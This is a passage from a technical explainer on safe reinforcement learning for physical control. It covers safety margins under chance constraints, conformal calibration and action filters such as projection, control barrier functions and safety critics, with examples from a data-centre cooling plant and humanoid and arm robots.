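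which means that the average cost must be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit when the acceptable risk is 2%. The standard deviation here describes how much the cost varies between runs, whereas BCOOLER's describes how much its networks disagree.

Canary gives a steadier training signal than a method that only counts violations, because it uses the cost of every run. At a 2% violation rate, a batch of 100 runs contains only about two violations to learn from.

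Tangri and Calliess tested it on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per method. Each cell below gives the share of runs that exceeded the cost limit, then the reward, both averaged over the second half of training.

| Method | Walking robot with a battery budget | Navigation around hazards | Crossing an icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 69.4%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |
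| Counting violations | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| Limiting the average cost of the worst 2% of runs | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

Canary had the fewest violations in every task but gave up a lot of reward. In the navigation task, Canary and the method that limits the worst 2% both met the target in 87% of training runs, but Canary earned less reward. Canary's guarantee assumes that the mean and variance are known exactly. With estimates from finite samples, it missed the 2% target in 8 of its 90 training runs.

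The experiment also gives strong evidence against relying on a Gaussian margin at low risks. In the walking task, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. A normal distribution would put the chance of exceeding it at around one in a billion, but the actual rate was 0.2%, about two million times higher. Cantelli's inequality allows up to 2.6% at that distance, which overestimates the risk by a factor of about 13. These costs are totals over whole runs of a simulated robot, and a plant's temperature errors may be closer to normally distributed. However, an engineer would need a great deal of data to confirm that the errors follow a normal distribution so far from the mean.

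### Tuning the margin on simulated violations

With a good simulator, an engineer can measure how large the margin must be. Process engineers call such a margin a *back-off*. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, tuned back-offs for a simulated bioreactor in which microorganisms make a blue pigment. The policy controlled the light and the supply of nitrate, with limits on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of pigment to biomass. Their procedure has four steps:

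1. Train a policy with no margin and simulate it many times.
2. Set an initial back-off for each limit and time step, from the gap between the average value and a high percentile.
3. Scale the back-offs, train a new policy with them and simulate it 1,000 times.
4. Adjust the scale and repeat until the share of runs without a violation is just high enough.

The target was for 99% of runs to have no violations, with 99% statistical confidence, which allows at most two failures in 1,000 runs. Almost half of the runs broke a limit without back-offs, because the best policy for the average run sits right at the limit. The policy with back-offs met the target, and its final pigment concentration was only about 2% lower, at 0.163 instead of 0.167.

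This is a much smaller loss than in Canary's experiments, partly because the back-offs fit the distribution of outcomes and don't have to cover every possible one. However, they rely on the simulated variation in starting conditions and growth rates matching the real variation. BCOOLER had no good enough simulator, and collecting the same evidence on the plant would be slow. If each run takes a day, showing 99% reliability with 99% confidence would take at least 459 days without a violation.

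### Setting the margin from measured errors

*Conformal calibration* sets the margin from measured prediction errors, without a simulator or an assumption about how the errors are distributed. The engineer takes records that the networks did not train on and subtracts the predicted peak from the actual peak in each one. With 99 errors and an acceptable risk of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than this margin, provided that it is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that it was equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

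The errors include plant noise as well as model uncertainty, so the margin covers both. The engineer can also divide each error by the spread at that moment and use the 95th smallest ratio as $\alpha$. If the errors in the running example are normally distributed, $\alpha$ is about 3.7. BCOOLER's value of 1 would be far too small for a 5% risk in this example.

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in a cooling plant. Errors at neighbouring steps share the same weather and cover overlapping periods, so 99 errors from one mild day are a poor guide to the errors in a hot week. The guarantee also holds only on average over all conditions. If a quarter of the steps fall on hot afternoons, a 5% overall risk could mean 20% on those afternoons and none at other times.

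### When a new policy changes the errors

Every way of setting a margin relies on past errors or assumptions about future errors, and both can become out of date when the policy changes. For instance, a smaller margin lets the plant run warmer, where the model may be less accurate. BCOOLER's policy changes daily, when the team retrains the networks. The optimiser's curse also shifts the errors, because the controller tends to choose actions whose peaks it has underestimated.

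| Margin | Size in the example at 5% risk | Assumption | How a new policy can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, with α = 1 | 0.3°F (not set from a risk) | The spread covers all the error | It reaches conditions where noise or shared errors are larger |
| Fixed offset | Chosen by the engineer | Larger errors are rare | It makes larger errors common |
| Gaussian | 1.1°F | Errors are normal, with known mean and variance | It changes the mean, variance or shape |
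| Cantelli | 2.9°F | The mean and variance are known | It changes the mean or variance |
| Back-off | Found by simulation | The simulator varies as the plant does | It exploits a mistake in the simulator |
| Conformal | 1.1°F if errors are normal | New errors are exchangeable with old ones | Its errors follow a different distribution |

Suppose a new policy chooses actions whose peaks average 0.3°F higher than predicted. The risk with the Gaussian margin rises from 5% to about 12%, while the Cantelli bound on the risk rises only from 5% to about 6%. A larger margin is less sensitive to this kind of shift, which is a practical reason for some caution even when the errors look normal.

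One repair is to add a second margin for the change of policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a conformal margin is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore sets the next margin to

$$r_{j+1}=q_j+M_{j+1}$$

where $q_j$ is the margin calibrated on the current policy and $M_{j+1}$ is a bound on how much the errors can grow under the next one. The difficulty is finding $M_{j+1}$, which requires a reliable limit on how strongly the surroundings react to a change in the policy. For a chiller plant, that is close to the knowledge the engineer lacked in the first place.

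Some methods instead adjust the margin as errors arrive. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one such method guarantees only the long-run average rate at which errors exceed the margin. At a plant, errors could therefore exceed the margin unusually often for a week after each update without violating the guarantee.

Prinster and colleagues limit how far the new policy can move. Their method, conformal policy control, starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is already acceptable and an optimised policy $\pi_t$ whose risk is unknown. It combines them by capping the probability of each action $a$ in situation $x$:

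$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\propto\min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the safe policy chooses setpoints of 44, 46 and 48°F with probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and the optimised policy chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. With $\beta=2$, the capped values are 10%, 30% and 2%. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become about 24%, 71% and 5%. The new policy usually chooses 46°F and rarely chooses 48°F, for which there is little evidence.

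The method chooses $\beta$ using records from the safe policy. To estimate the average loss, it gives more weight to actions the new policy would take more often and adds an allowance for the worst possible next outcome. It starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it until any further increase would push the estimate above the acceptable risk. The researchers prove that the true average loss is then at most the acceptable risk plus a term that depends on how much $\beta$ would change if one record were different.

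In tests on choosing training data for three prediction tasks, the method kept the violation rate at its 20% target while the prediction error fell. In a simulated sequence-design task without the method, more than 80% of the optimised policy's proposals eventually broke the constraints. Using the method with a loose risk limit, above 60%, reduced wasted trials and slightly improved the final results. None of these tasks involved running a physical plant.

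Two of its requirements would be hard to meet in a plant like BCOOLER's. First, the safe policy must sometimes try the actions that the new policy would take. A rule-based controller gives one command a probability of 100% and every other command zero, so the cap would never allow a different command, though BCOOLER's own exploration would provide some usable variety. Second, the method assumes that the situations stay similar when the policy changes, but in a cooling plant each action affects the temperatures from which the next one starts.

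### What theory says about tighter limits

Theorists have studied margins in constrained Markov decision processes, where a budget limits the average total cost of a run. They tighten the budget early in learning and relax it as the controller gathers data. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that a controller can stay within the budget in every run, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if it starts with a policy known to stay strictly below the budget.

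Suppose the budget is three violating steps a day and the known policy averages one. The learner starts with the known policy and estimates the cost of each combination of state and action, adding a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has tried that combination. It starts to consider other policies once the known policy's estimated cost, including margins, falls below two, which is halfway between one and three. Among the policies whose estimated cost with margins is within the budget, it picks the one that could earn the most reward. Trying a combination four times as often halves its margin, so more policies become available as the learner gathers data.

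The learner needs a known safe policy to follow at the start, when no other policy is known to be safe. If it is given only the cost of a strictly safe policy, and not the policy itself, it may go over the budget early on, but researchers can still keep the total excess below a constant that doesn't grow with the number of runs.

*Slack* is the gap between the known policy's cost and the budget, and it gives the learner room to experiment. If the known policy averaged 2.5 violating steps instead of one, the slack would fall from 2 to 0.5 and the main term in the bound on lost reward would be four times as large. With no slack, any untested change could exceed the budget. A plant's old controller is the obvious candidate for the known policy, but the rule-based controllers in the BCOOLER study sometimes broke the observation constraints, so an engineer would have to measure such a controller's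 slack before using it this way.

"Zero violation" here means that the expected number of violating steps stays within the budget, so individual readings may still exceed their limits. A budget of zero would rule this out, but the theorem would not apply because it requires slack, and no policy can average fewer than zero violating steps.

The theory also shows how much reward a margin can cost. Suppose that an engineer reduces the budget from $b$ to $b-\Delta$, and that the safest possible policy has a slack of $\zeta$. One way to meet the tighter budget is to use the safest policy on a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of days and the best policy for the original budget on the rest. The average cost is then at most

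$$\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\right)b+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}(b-\zeta)=b-\Delta$$

If each of the $H$ steps in a day earns a reward between 0 and 1, the margin reduces the daily reward by at most $\Delta H/\zeta$. For a budget tightened by $\Delta = 0.5$, the reduction is at most a quarter of the maximum reward when the slack $\zeta$ is 2, and at most half when it is 1.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use this bound to compare two goals. If the final policy may exceed the budget slightly, the number of runs needed to learn it grows roughly as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in reward. If the policy must not exceed the budget at all, the number grows as $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. For a day of $H = 288$ steps and a slack of $\zeta = 2$, the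 second expression is about 20,000 times the first.

These formulas omit constants and apply to problems with a finite list of states that the learner can visit repeatedly. Even if each of BCOOLER's 50 measurements could take only two values, there would be about $10^{15}$ states. So the formulas don't give a margin for a real plant, though they show that a known safe policy, plenty of slack and tolerance for small violations make the problem easier.

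Sometimes the limit itself is uncertain. Some of BCOOLER's bounds depend on changing measurements, so the controller has to predict both the reading and the bound. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) study limits that a learner must estimate from recent observations. A cautious estimate of the limit reduces violations but can lower reward, and an optimistic one does the opposite. The cautious estimate also requires at least one policy that satisfies the tightened limit with room to spare.

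### Too small, too large, or no action left

When a margin is too small, predictions just inside the limit are followed by readings just outside it. The engineer can compare how often the controller's chosen actions led to violations with the risk the margin was meant to allow.

A margin that is too large triggers no alarms. In the running example, replacing the Gaussian margin with the Cantelli margin makes the water 1.8°F colder whenever the temperature limit determines the choice, and the only sign is a higher energy bill. If thousands of readings never come close to the limit, the margin may be larger than necessary.

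Margins on both sides of a reading can also leave no room between them. If the water must stay between 42 and 45°F, Gaussian margins of 1.1°F leave a range of 0.8°F for the predictions, but Cantelli margins of 2.9°F leave none. Sharing a 1% risk among 24 limits requires a Cantelli margin of 49 standard deviations, which is 14.7°F even when the standard deviation is only 0.3°F. The predicted peak would then have to be 30.3°F or lower, which is below the freezing point of water and nearly ten degrees below the lowest setpoint BCOOLER can send.

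If the margin is based on the spread of the networks' predictions, BCOOLER is most likely to run out of allowed actions in unfamiliar conditions such as a heatwave, when the networks disagree most. The rule-based controller then takes over. The learned controller may have a low violation count because it wasn't running on the hardest days, so an engineer who widens the margin should also record how often the rule-based controller takes over.

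## Filtering actions before they reach the equipment

The margin sets how strict an action filter is, and the filter's design determines how far ahead it checks and what replaces a blocked command. Engineers choose a design mainly based on what they know about the plant and how quickly the controller must act.

### Searching through permitted actions

In BCOOLER, the filter is part of the search for an action. Many learned controllers use a *policy network*, which turns sensor readings directly into a command. Luo and colleagues decided against one because it is hard to build a network whose outputs satisfy so many complex limits. Instead, BCOOLER does the following at each control step:

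1. It draws several values for each continuous command. Most are close to the previous value, for fine adjustments, and a few are further away.
2. It combines these with the possible settings of the other commands, such as the number of pumps. It builds the combinations one command at a time and drops any that already break an action constraint.
3. If more than 100,000 combinations remain, it keeps a random selection of about that many.
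4. Its ten networks predict the energy use and the worst readings for each remaining action.
5. It discards every action whose predicted worst reading, with the margin, breaks an observation constraint.
6. Except when exploring, it sends the action with the lowest predicted energy use, plus a margin for uncertainty.

Dropping combinations early makes the search feasible. Seven of the 12 commands are continuous. Even four values for each of them, combined with every setting of the other five, would give about 7 million combinations. The action constraints typically reduce this to about 100,000, which BCOOLER can score within the minute available for each decision.

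A search can handle limits of any form, including nested formulas, and commands that must be whole numbers. It needs no equations for the plant, only a violation predictor. It also looks for the most efficient action that passes, while a filter that corrects a single proposal may return a less efficient one. But the number of combinations multiplies with every additional command. A humanoid robot with 29 joints and four values per joint has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ combinations, and it must choose one many times a second.

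### Moving an action to the nearest permitted one

When there are too many actions to list, a filter can start from one proposed action and change it as little as possible. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), an early example, notes that a classifier can prune unsafe actions from a list, but that continuous commands leave infinitely many candidates. Its method instead relies on physical quantities changing smoothly, and learns how actions affect them from records of single steps taken with random commands.

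The usual correction is a *projection*, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one. If $a$ is the proposed action and the limit has the linear form $g^\top u \le b$, the filter sends

$$u = a - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g^\top a - b}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right) g$$

Suppose two chillers feed one pipe, and the larger one supplies three quarters of the water. If $a_1$ is the larger chiller's setpoint and $a_2$ is the smaller one's, the mixed water has a temperature of $0.75\,a_1 + 0.25\,a_2$, which must not exceed 45°F. The policy proposes 46°F and 47°F, which would give 46.25°F, or 1.25 degrees too warm. Here $g = (0.75, 0.25)$ and $\lVert g\rVert^2 = 0.625$, so the filter subtracts $(1.25/0.625)\,g = 2g$ from the setpoints. This lowers the larger chiller's setpoint by 1.5 degrees to 44.5°F and the smaller one's by 0.5 degrees to 46.5°F, which brings the mixture to exactly 45°F.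 The larger chiller's setpoint changes more because it has more effect on the mixture's temperature.

Other pairs of setpoints also give 45°F, and one of them may use less energy, but projection doesn't search for it. The result also depends on how the engineer scales the commands. Without scaling, if one command is in degrees and another in gallons per minute, a change of 100 gallons per minute counts as much as a change of 100 degrees.

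With several linear limits there is no such short formula, so the filter solves a *quadratic program*, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear limits. There is always a single nearest action if the permitted set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted actions stays within the set. Pump counts don't form a convex set, and the actions that pass BCOOLER's neural networks generally don't either. An engineer would have to approximate the networks with a linear formula near the proposed action, which would add another source of error.

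### Limiting how fast the plant approaches a limit

A *control barrier function*, $h$, measures how far the plant is from its limit. It is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit itself. For a 45°F limit on the temperature $T$, a simple choice is $h = 45 - T$. The filter accepts an action only if

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\kappa)\,h_t$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest fraction of the remaining distance that the plant may use up in one step. Suppose that the water is at 44°F and $\kappa$ is 30%. Then $h$ is 1 now and must be at least 0.7 after the next step, so the next temperature may be at most 44.3°F. The following steps allow 44.51°F and 44.66°F. The water can get ever closer to 45°F but cannot cross it. With $\kappa = 1$, the rule would allow it to jump to 45°F in a single step.

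This assumes an exact model. If predictions can be 0.2°F too low, the filter must accept only predicted temperatures up to 44.1°F. Without that allowance, errors build up over repeated steps. In the worst case, each step leaves $h$ at $0.7h - 0.2$, which settles at −0.67, so an error of 0.2°F can take the water to 45.67°F. The allowance prevents this, but it also means the controller must plan to cool the water whenever it is above 44.33°F, because a plan to hold the temperature steady would no longer satisfy the rule.

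The rule also works only if the plant has an action that satisfies it. If all the chillers are at full power and the water is still warming by half a degree per step, no action can keep the next reading below 44.3°F. A function is a valid barrier only if every state inside the limit has an available action that satisfies the rule. To find such a function, the engineer needs to know how the plant's state changes and how strong its actuators are.

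Robotics engineers often know both. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, limit the acceleration of each joint according to its position $q$ and speed $v$:

$$\dot v \le -\lambda v + \frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\,(q_{\max} - q)$$

The engineer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how sharply the joint may approach its limit, and $\zeta$, which is at least 1 and makes the approach more gradual as it increases. In the earlier example, the joint is 0.1 radians from its limit and can brake at up to 10 radians per second squared. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\zeta = 1$, the rule requires braking at 7.5 radians per second squared if the joint is moving at 1 radian per second, but at 17.5 if it is moving at 2 radians per second, which is more than it can manage. The filter therefore needs to act sooner at the higher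 speed, and with these settings it starts to slow the joint 0.8 radians from the limit. At each control step, a quadratic program combines this rule with limits on speed, torque and collisions, and finds the permitted motion closest to the one the policy proposed.

### Checking that a safe way back remains

A *predictive safety filter* looks further ahead. In the form that Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, describe, it plans a sequence of $N$ commands and keeps the first one close to the proposal $a$:

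$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\;\; x_k, u_k \text{ within limits},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{X}_f$$

Here $x_k$ is the predicted state, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are a linear model of the plant. The set $\mathcal{X}_f$ contains states from which the plant can stay safe indefinitely. Only $u_0$ goes to the equipment, and the filter makes a new plan at the next step.

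A simpler version simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed fallback controller. It accepts the action if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a safe state. This would prevent the chiller mistake that a 15-minute prediction misses. The filter would reject the shutdown because the load would reach 570 tons before the fallback could restart the chiller, and the remaining chiller could supply only 500 tons. The check requires a model and a load forecast that are accurate for two hours.

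A *safety critic* replaces the simulation with a learned estimate. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train one for a humanoid robot. If $e(s)$ is the amount by which state $s$ exceeds a limit, the ideal critic satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{e(s),\; \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The critic gives the worst excess that will follow an action if the controller then does everything it can to stay safe. Suppose that the water is at 44°F, so $e$ is −1. If switching off a chiller leads to a peak of at least 46.2°F whatever happens next, $Q$ is 1.2 and the filter rejects it. If another action makes it possible to stay at or below 44.5°F, $Q$ is −0.5 and the filter accepts it. BCOOLER's violation predictor instead assumes that control continues as it did in the data.

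A critic needs no equations, but it has to learn from unsafe states as well as safe ones, and its estimates come without a guarantee. Yin and colleagues try to recover the guarantee by keeping the quadratic program and learning its limits through reinforcement learning. Their certificate checks whether any combination of a safe state and a proposed command could lead to an unsafe next state. This check uses the matrices $A$ and $B$, so the proof requires a model of the plant even if the filter was trained without one. The check also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program fully, but the filter is fast because it stops after a small number of iterations, such as ten.

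| Filter | What the engineer must supply | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Search and reject | A violation predictor that works for any action | There are few commands, some are whole numbers, and there are seconds or minutes to decide |
| Projection | A formula for the permitted set, preferably linear | Commands are continuous and act quickly |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion, actuator limits and a bound on model error | The physics is well understood and control is fast |
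| Predictive filter | A model accurate over the whole horizon, and a safe state to end in | Actions have delayed effects and there is time to compute |
| Safety critic | A simulator or data that include unsafe states | There are too many commands to search and no usable equations |

### Experiments with and without a filter

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their barrier filter on two real robots. The simpler one was a Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints, running a published policy trained without any safety limits. In normal use, the arm moved back and forth between two points 200 mm apart, and the filter made no measurable difference to its path. The team then started the arm from a position it had not started from in training. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the joint stayed within its limit.

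The other robot was a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy had learned to respect several limits during training. The team ran it for about a minute with no filter and with each of two versions of the filter, one minimising the change in torque and the other the change in acceleration. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

| Limit | Policy alone | Torque version | Acceleration version |
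|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version reduced total violations by 92%, but almost all of the reduction was in torque violations. Torque is a command, so its limit is an action constraint that simple clipping could also enforce. The speed limits apply to how the joints move after the command. One version reduced speed violations by about a quarter, and the other had more than the policy alone. Each run lasted only about a minute, so these differences could be chance.

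In simulation, both versions eliminated every violation. The difference on the real robot is consistent with model error. The H1's official description had a mass error of more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight, and the team could correct this only approximately. The filter also estimates outside forces with a short delay, which matters when a foot hits the ground.

A filter enforces only the limits built into it. In 200 simulated trials with fast walking commands, a run ended when the robot fell or broke a safety limit. The unfiltered policy lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, and the two filtered versions lasted 2.96 and 3.10 seconds. The filter kept the joints within their limits, but the robot still fell over. When the team let the unfiltered policy continue despite its violations, it stayed up about as long as the filtered versions.

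FAITH uses a learned filter on a different humanoid, the 29-joint Unitree G1. A safety critic estimates the harm from each action, and a second network learns the smallest correction that brings the estimate down to an acceptable level. If no action is acceptable, the same network searches for the one with the least predicted harm. In simulation, the robot had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. In a harder test, a push at the start often made this difficult or impossible. Falling over outside the area counted as safe.

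Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with an unfiltered policy and with a simple barrier filter, which treats the robot as a point that follows speed commands instantly. A higher gain lets the robot approach the area faster. Each cell gives the share of safe runs out of 4,096, then the average reward.

| Controller | Walking | Walking after a push |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37%, 2,428 | 21.53%, 123 |
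| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95%, 2,094 | 84.52%, 116 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71%, 2,362 | 78.56%, 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95%, 2,365 | 85.45%, 80 |

Both kinds of filter greatly improved safety, but FAITH's advantage over the best barrier setting was much smaller. In ordinary walking, the barrier filter with a gain of 1 earned almost the same reward as FAITH but had about 12 unsafe runs to FAITH's two. After a push, FAITH was about one percentage point safer than the barrier filter with a gain of 0, but earned less reward because it sometimes made the robot fall over, away from the person. The team also demonstrated FAITH on a real G1 but did not measure how often it was safe.

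FAITH's policy was trained with the filter on, so comparing it with the unfiltered policy doesn't separate the effect of training with the filter from the effect of using it during operation. The researchers separated these effects with *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, on two small simulated systems instead of the humanoid. The first is a body that moves along a line with limited acceleration and earns more reward outside its safe range. The second is Car-Circle, a benchmark in which a small vehicle drives around a circle between walls. Each cell gives the share of safe runs, then the reward. A higher reward is better, even when it is negative.

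| Version | Body on a line | Car-Circle |
|---|---|---|
| FAITH | 100%, −220.6 | 100%, 19.2 |
| New policy trained with the finished filter | 99.98%, −221.1 | 100%, 18.5 |
| Policy not trained through the filter | 97.5%, −230.5 | 98.4%, 9.0 |
| No practice data from the safest available actions | 83.9%, −221.6 | 97.7%, 18.2 |
| Search through 1,025 random actions instead of a network | 100%, −220.7 | 96.9%, 18.8 |
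| Safety weight cut to a quarter | 0.01%, −208.2 | 95.3%, 19.0 |
| Safety weight doubled | 100%, −221.4 | 100%, 17.9 |

The safety weight sets how much predicted harm matters relative to changing the proposed action when the filter is trained. Cutting the weight to a quarter of its value made the filter useless on the line. FAITH moves the penalty from the policy's reward to the filter's training, but the engineer still has to choose its size. Too large a weight did little damage here, so this penalty is easier to set than the ones for room temperature.

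The search was 18 times slower than the network and less safe in Car-Circle. One possible reason it was less safe is the optimiser's curse, since a search can find individual actions whose harm the critic underestimates. The experiment does not test this, and it used only three training runs per version.

The published evidence for data centres is thinner. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) describes a cooling controller that first learned to imitate an existing one and then had its unsafe actions corrected before use. It broke temperature limits far less often than a controller that learned from penalties, and still saved substantial power. The review gives no figures for these results, and some of the improvement may come from the imitation rather than the filter. Of the 28 control studies in the review, 18 used only simulation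 and five reached physical hardware or a working facility.

### Do filters spoil learning?

A common objection to filtering is that a policy cannot learn properly if the filter keeps changing its actions. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, identify one cause, which they call *action aliasing*. Suppose that a filter reduces every setpoint above 45°F to 45°F. Proposals of 47°F and 52°F then have the same effect, so the policy gets no extra reward for moving from 52°F to 47°F, even though 47°F is closer to a permitted setpoint.

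How much a filter harms learning depends on how the engineer connects it to the learning algorithm. The engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the policy receives only the results of its proposals. The action-value estimate should then be the same for all proposals that lead to the same action, although errors in the estimate may still produce a gradient that changes the policy. The engineer can also make the filter the last layer of the policy network, so that the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the filtered action. If the filter uses projection, a small change in the proposal along the direction of the correction doesn't change the filtered action.

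Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on four simulated tasks, including one that balanced a building's indoor temperature against its electricity cost. With an algorithm that always chooses the same action in the same state, putting the filter inside the policy caused some training runs to fail in the three more complex tasks, while treating it as part of the environment caused no such failures. The two arrangements were equivalent with an algorithm that chooses actions at random from a learned distribution.

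The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a-u\rVert^2$$

With $w = 1$, the penalty is 4 points for proposing 47°F and 49 points for proposing 52°F, so the policy can learn to move towards the limit. Such penalties improved most results, but large values of $w$ made performance much worse in one balancing task. When the filter was inside the policy, adding similar terms to the training objective overcame the failures.

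BCOOLER has no policy network, so it avoids this problem in its usual form. But the building management system can still alter BCOOLER's recommendations. If the training data recorded only the recommended setpoint, the networks would learn that raising the setpoint above a certain value has no effect. Engineers should therefore record both the recommended setpoint and the one the equipment received.

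Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, answer the broader objection with a theorem. It states that a policy that is optimal with the filter in place earns as much as the best policy that never breaks a limit. The argument is short. Every safe action remains available, and every unsafe action has the effect of some safe one. The policy therefore has exactly the same range of effects to choose from as one that was designed around the limits. The theorem has these conditions:

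- The filter is perfect. It changes an action only if that action could take the plant to a state from which safety is no longer certain, and it always replaces such an action with a safe one.
- Every training run starts in a state from which the plant can stay safe indefinitely.
- The plant, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and the reward is bounded.
- The same filter runs during training and in use.

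A cooling plant does not meet several of these conditions. Its chillers get dirty and its sensors drift. Its filter has a margin, so it blocks some safe actions, and the best filtered policy loses any savings they would have brought. Hot weather also makes it unrealistic to be completely certain about future readings. The theorem covers only the best policy that learning could eventually reach, not how quickly or reliably an algorithm reaches it. Action aliasing can therefore still stop an algorithm from finding that policy, even though the filter permits it.

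Oh and colleagues' experiments suggest that approximate filters can also work well. They trained a simulated vehicle on two tasks, with five training runs per method. A filter that simulated each action followed by a fallback had no violations during training. A filter based on a learned critic had some, but fewer than either method without a filter. Final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those without. On the task of driving around a circle, the simulating filter also made learning faster, probably because the vehicle spent less time on actions that led into a wall. Avoiding every violation depended on simulating the vehicle accurately, which was easy in these experiments because the vehicle was itself simulated.

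*District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (2021) found a similar benefit from adding a "safe layer" to a controller for a simulated network that cools several buildings and cuts its power use when the electricity grid needs support. With the layer, the controller kept strictly to its power cap, needed fewer training runs and reached a better final reward (−30, compared with −45 without the layer).

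### Adding the filter before or after training

The FAITH ablations in Car-Circle give the most direct comparison. A policy that had not trained through the filter earned less than half as much reward once the filter was added, because it kept proposing actions that the filter had to change and never learned to do well with the corrected ones. Safety also fell slightly. The paper suggests that this policy's unsafe proposals filled the training data and made a good filter harder to learn.

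By contrast, Muraccioli and colleagues added their filter to finished policies and found no measurable loss of performance on the arm in normal use. The filter had little to correct there, so the policy had little to adapt to. The results are consistent if the performance lost by adding a filter late depends on how often the filter intervenes. In a cooling plant, an energy-saving policy is likely to operate close to its temperature limit for hours at a time, which is a reason to train it with the filter in place.

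Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, also recommend training the filter first and keeping it throughout. They tested this on four-legged robots in a simulated game where each robot tries to cross the other's line. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. Their robots won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods, but the methods differed in many ways, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from training with the filter.

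A policy trained with the filter in place may learn to propose unsafe actions because the filter always corrects them, so switching the filter off can be dangerous. Relaxing a limit can have the same effect on a smaller scale, since actions that the filter used to block now reach the equipment. Adding the filter after training makes it easier to change the limits without retraining. In either case, the engineer should test the policy and filter together after each change.

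### What a guarantee covers and how it fails

Under a typical formal guarantee for a filter, the plant stays within the limits set in the filter if it starts in a safe state, the model's error stays within a known bound, the filter can find a permitted action at every step, and the equipment carries out that action. Each of these assumptions can fail on real equipment.

**The model is wrong.** For the H1's speed limits, Muraccioli and colleagues prove that an error of up to $\delta$ in the predicted acceleration can take a joint's speed past its limit by at most $\delta/\lambda$. This bound is the same kind of result as the 0.67°F overshoot in the cooling example. It helps only if the engineer has a reliable value for $\delta$, and a drifting sensor or a dirty chiller can push the error above a value that was correct when measured.

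**A filter can fail when the actuators are too weak to make the changes it assumes.** In the test with a body on a line, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with two conventional barrier filters. One accounted for the body's limited acceleration and kept every run safe. The other assumed that the body could change speed instantly. It kept 99.95% of runs safe with a cautious setting, but none with a less cautious one.

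**There is no permitted correction.** When limits conflict, no action satisfies all of them, so a projection fails. This happened to the H1 filter on simulated rough ground, at a rate of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. The team tried two responses, slowing all the joints or temporarily using the original policy with its torque capped. The robot stayed up for about the same time with both, and neither had a guarantee. The engineer has to choose a response in advance, such as a least-harm action, as in FAITH, or a return to the old controller.

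**A constraint can be violated between readings.** A filter that checks the plant every five minutes can measure 45°F at 10:00 and again at 10:05 and miss a peak in between. If the water can warm or cool by at most 0.1°F a minute, that peak could be as high as 45.25°F. The engineer can add 0.25°F to the margin or check more often. Muraccioli and colleagues ran the H1's policy 40 times a second and its filter 400 times a second.

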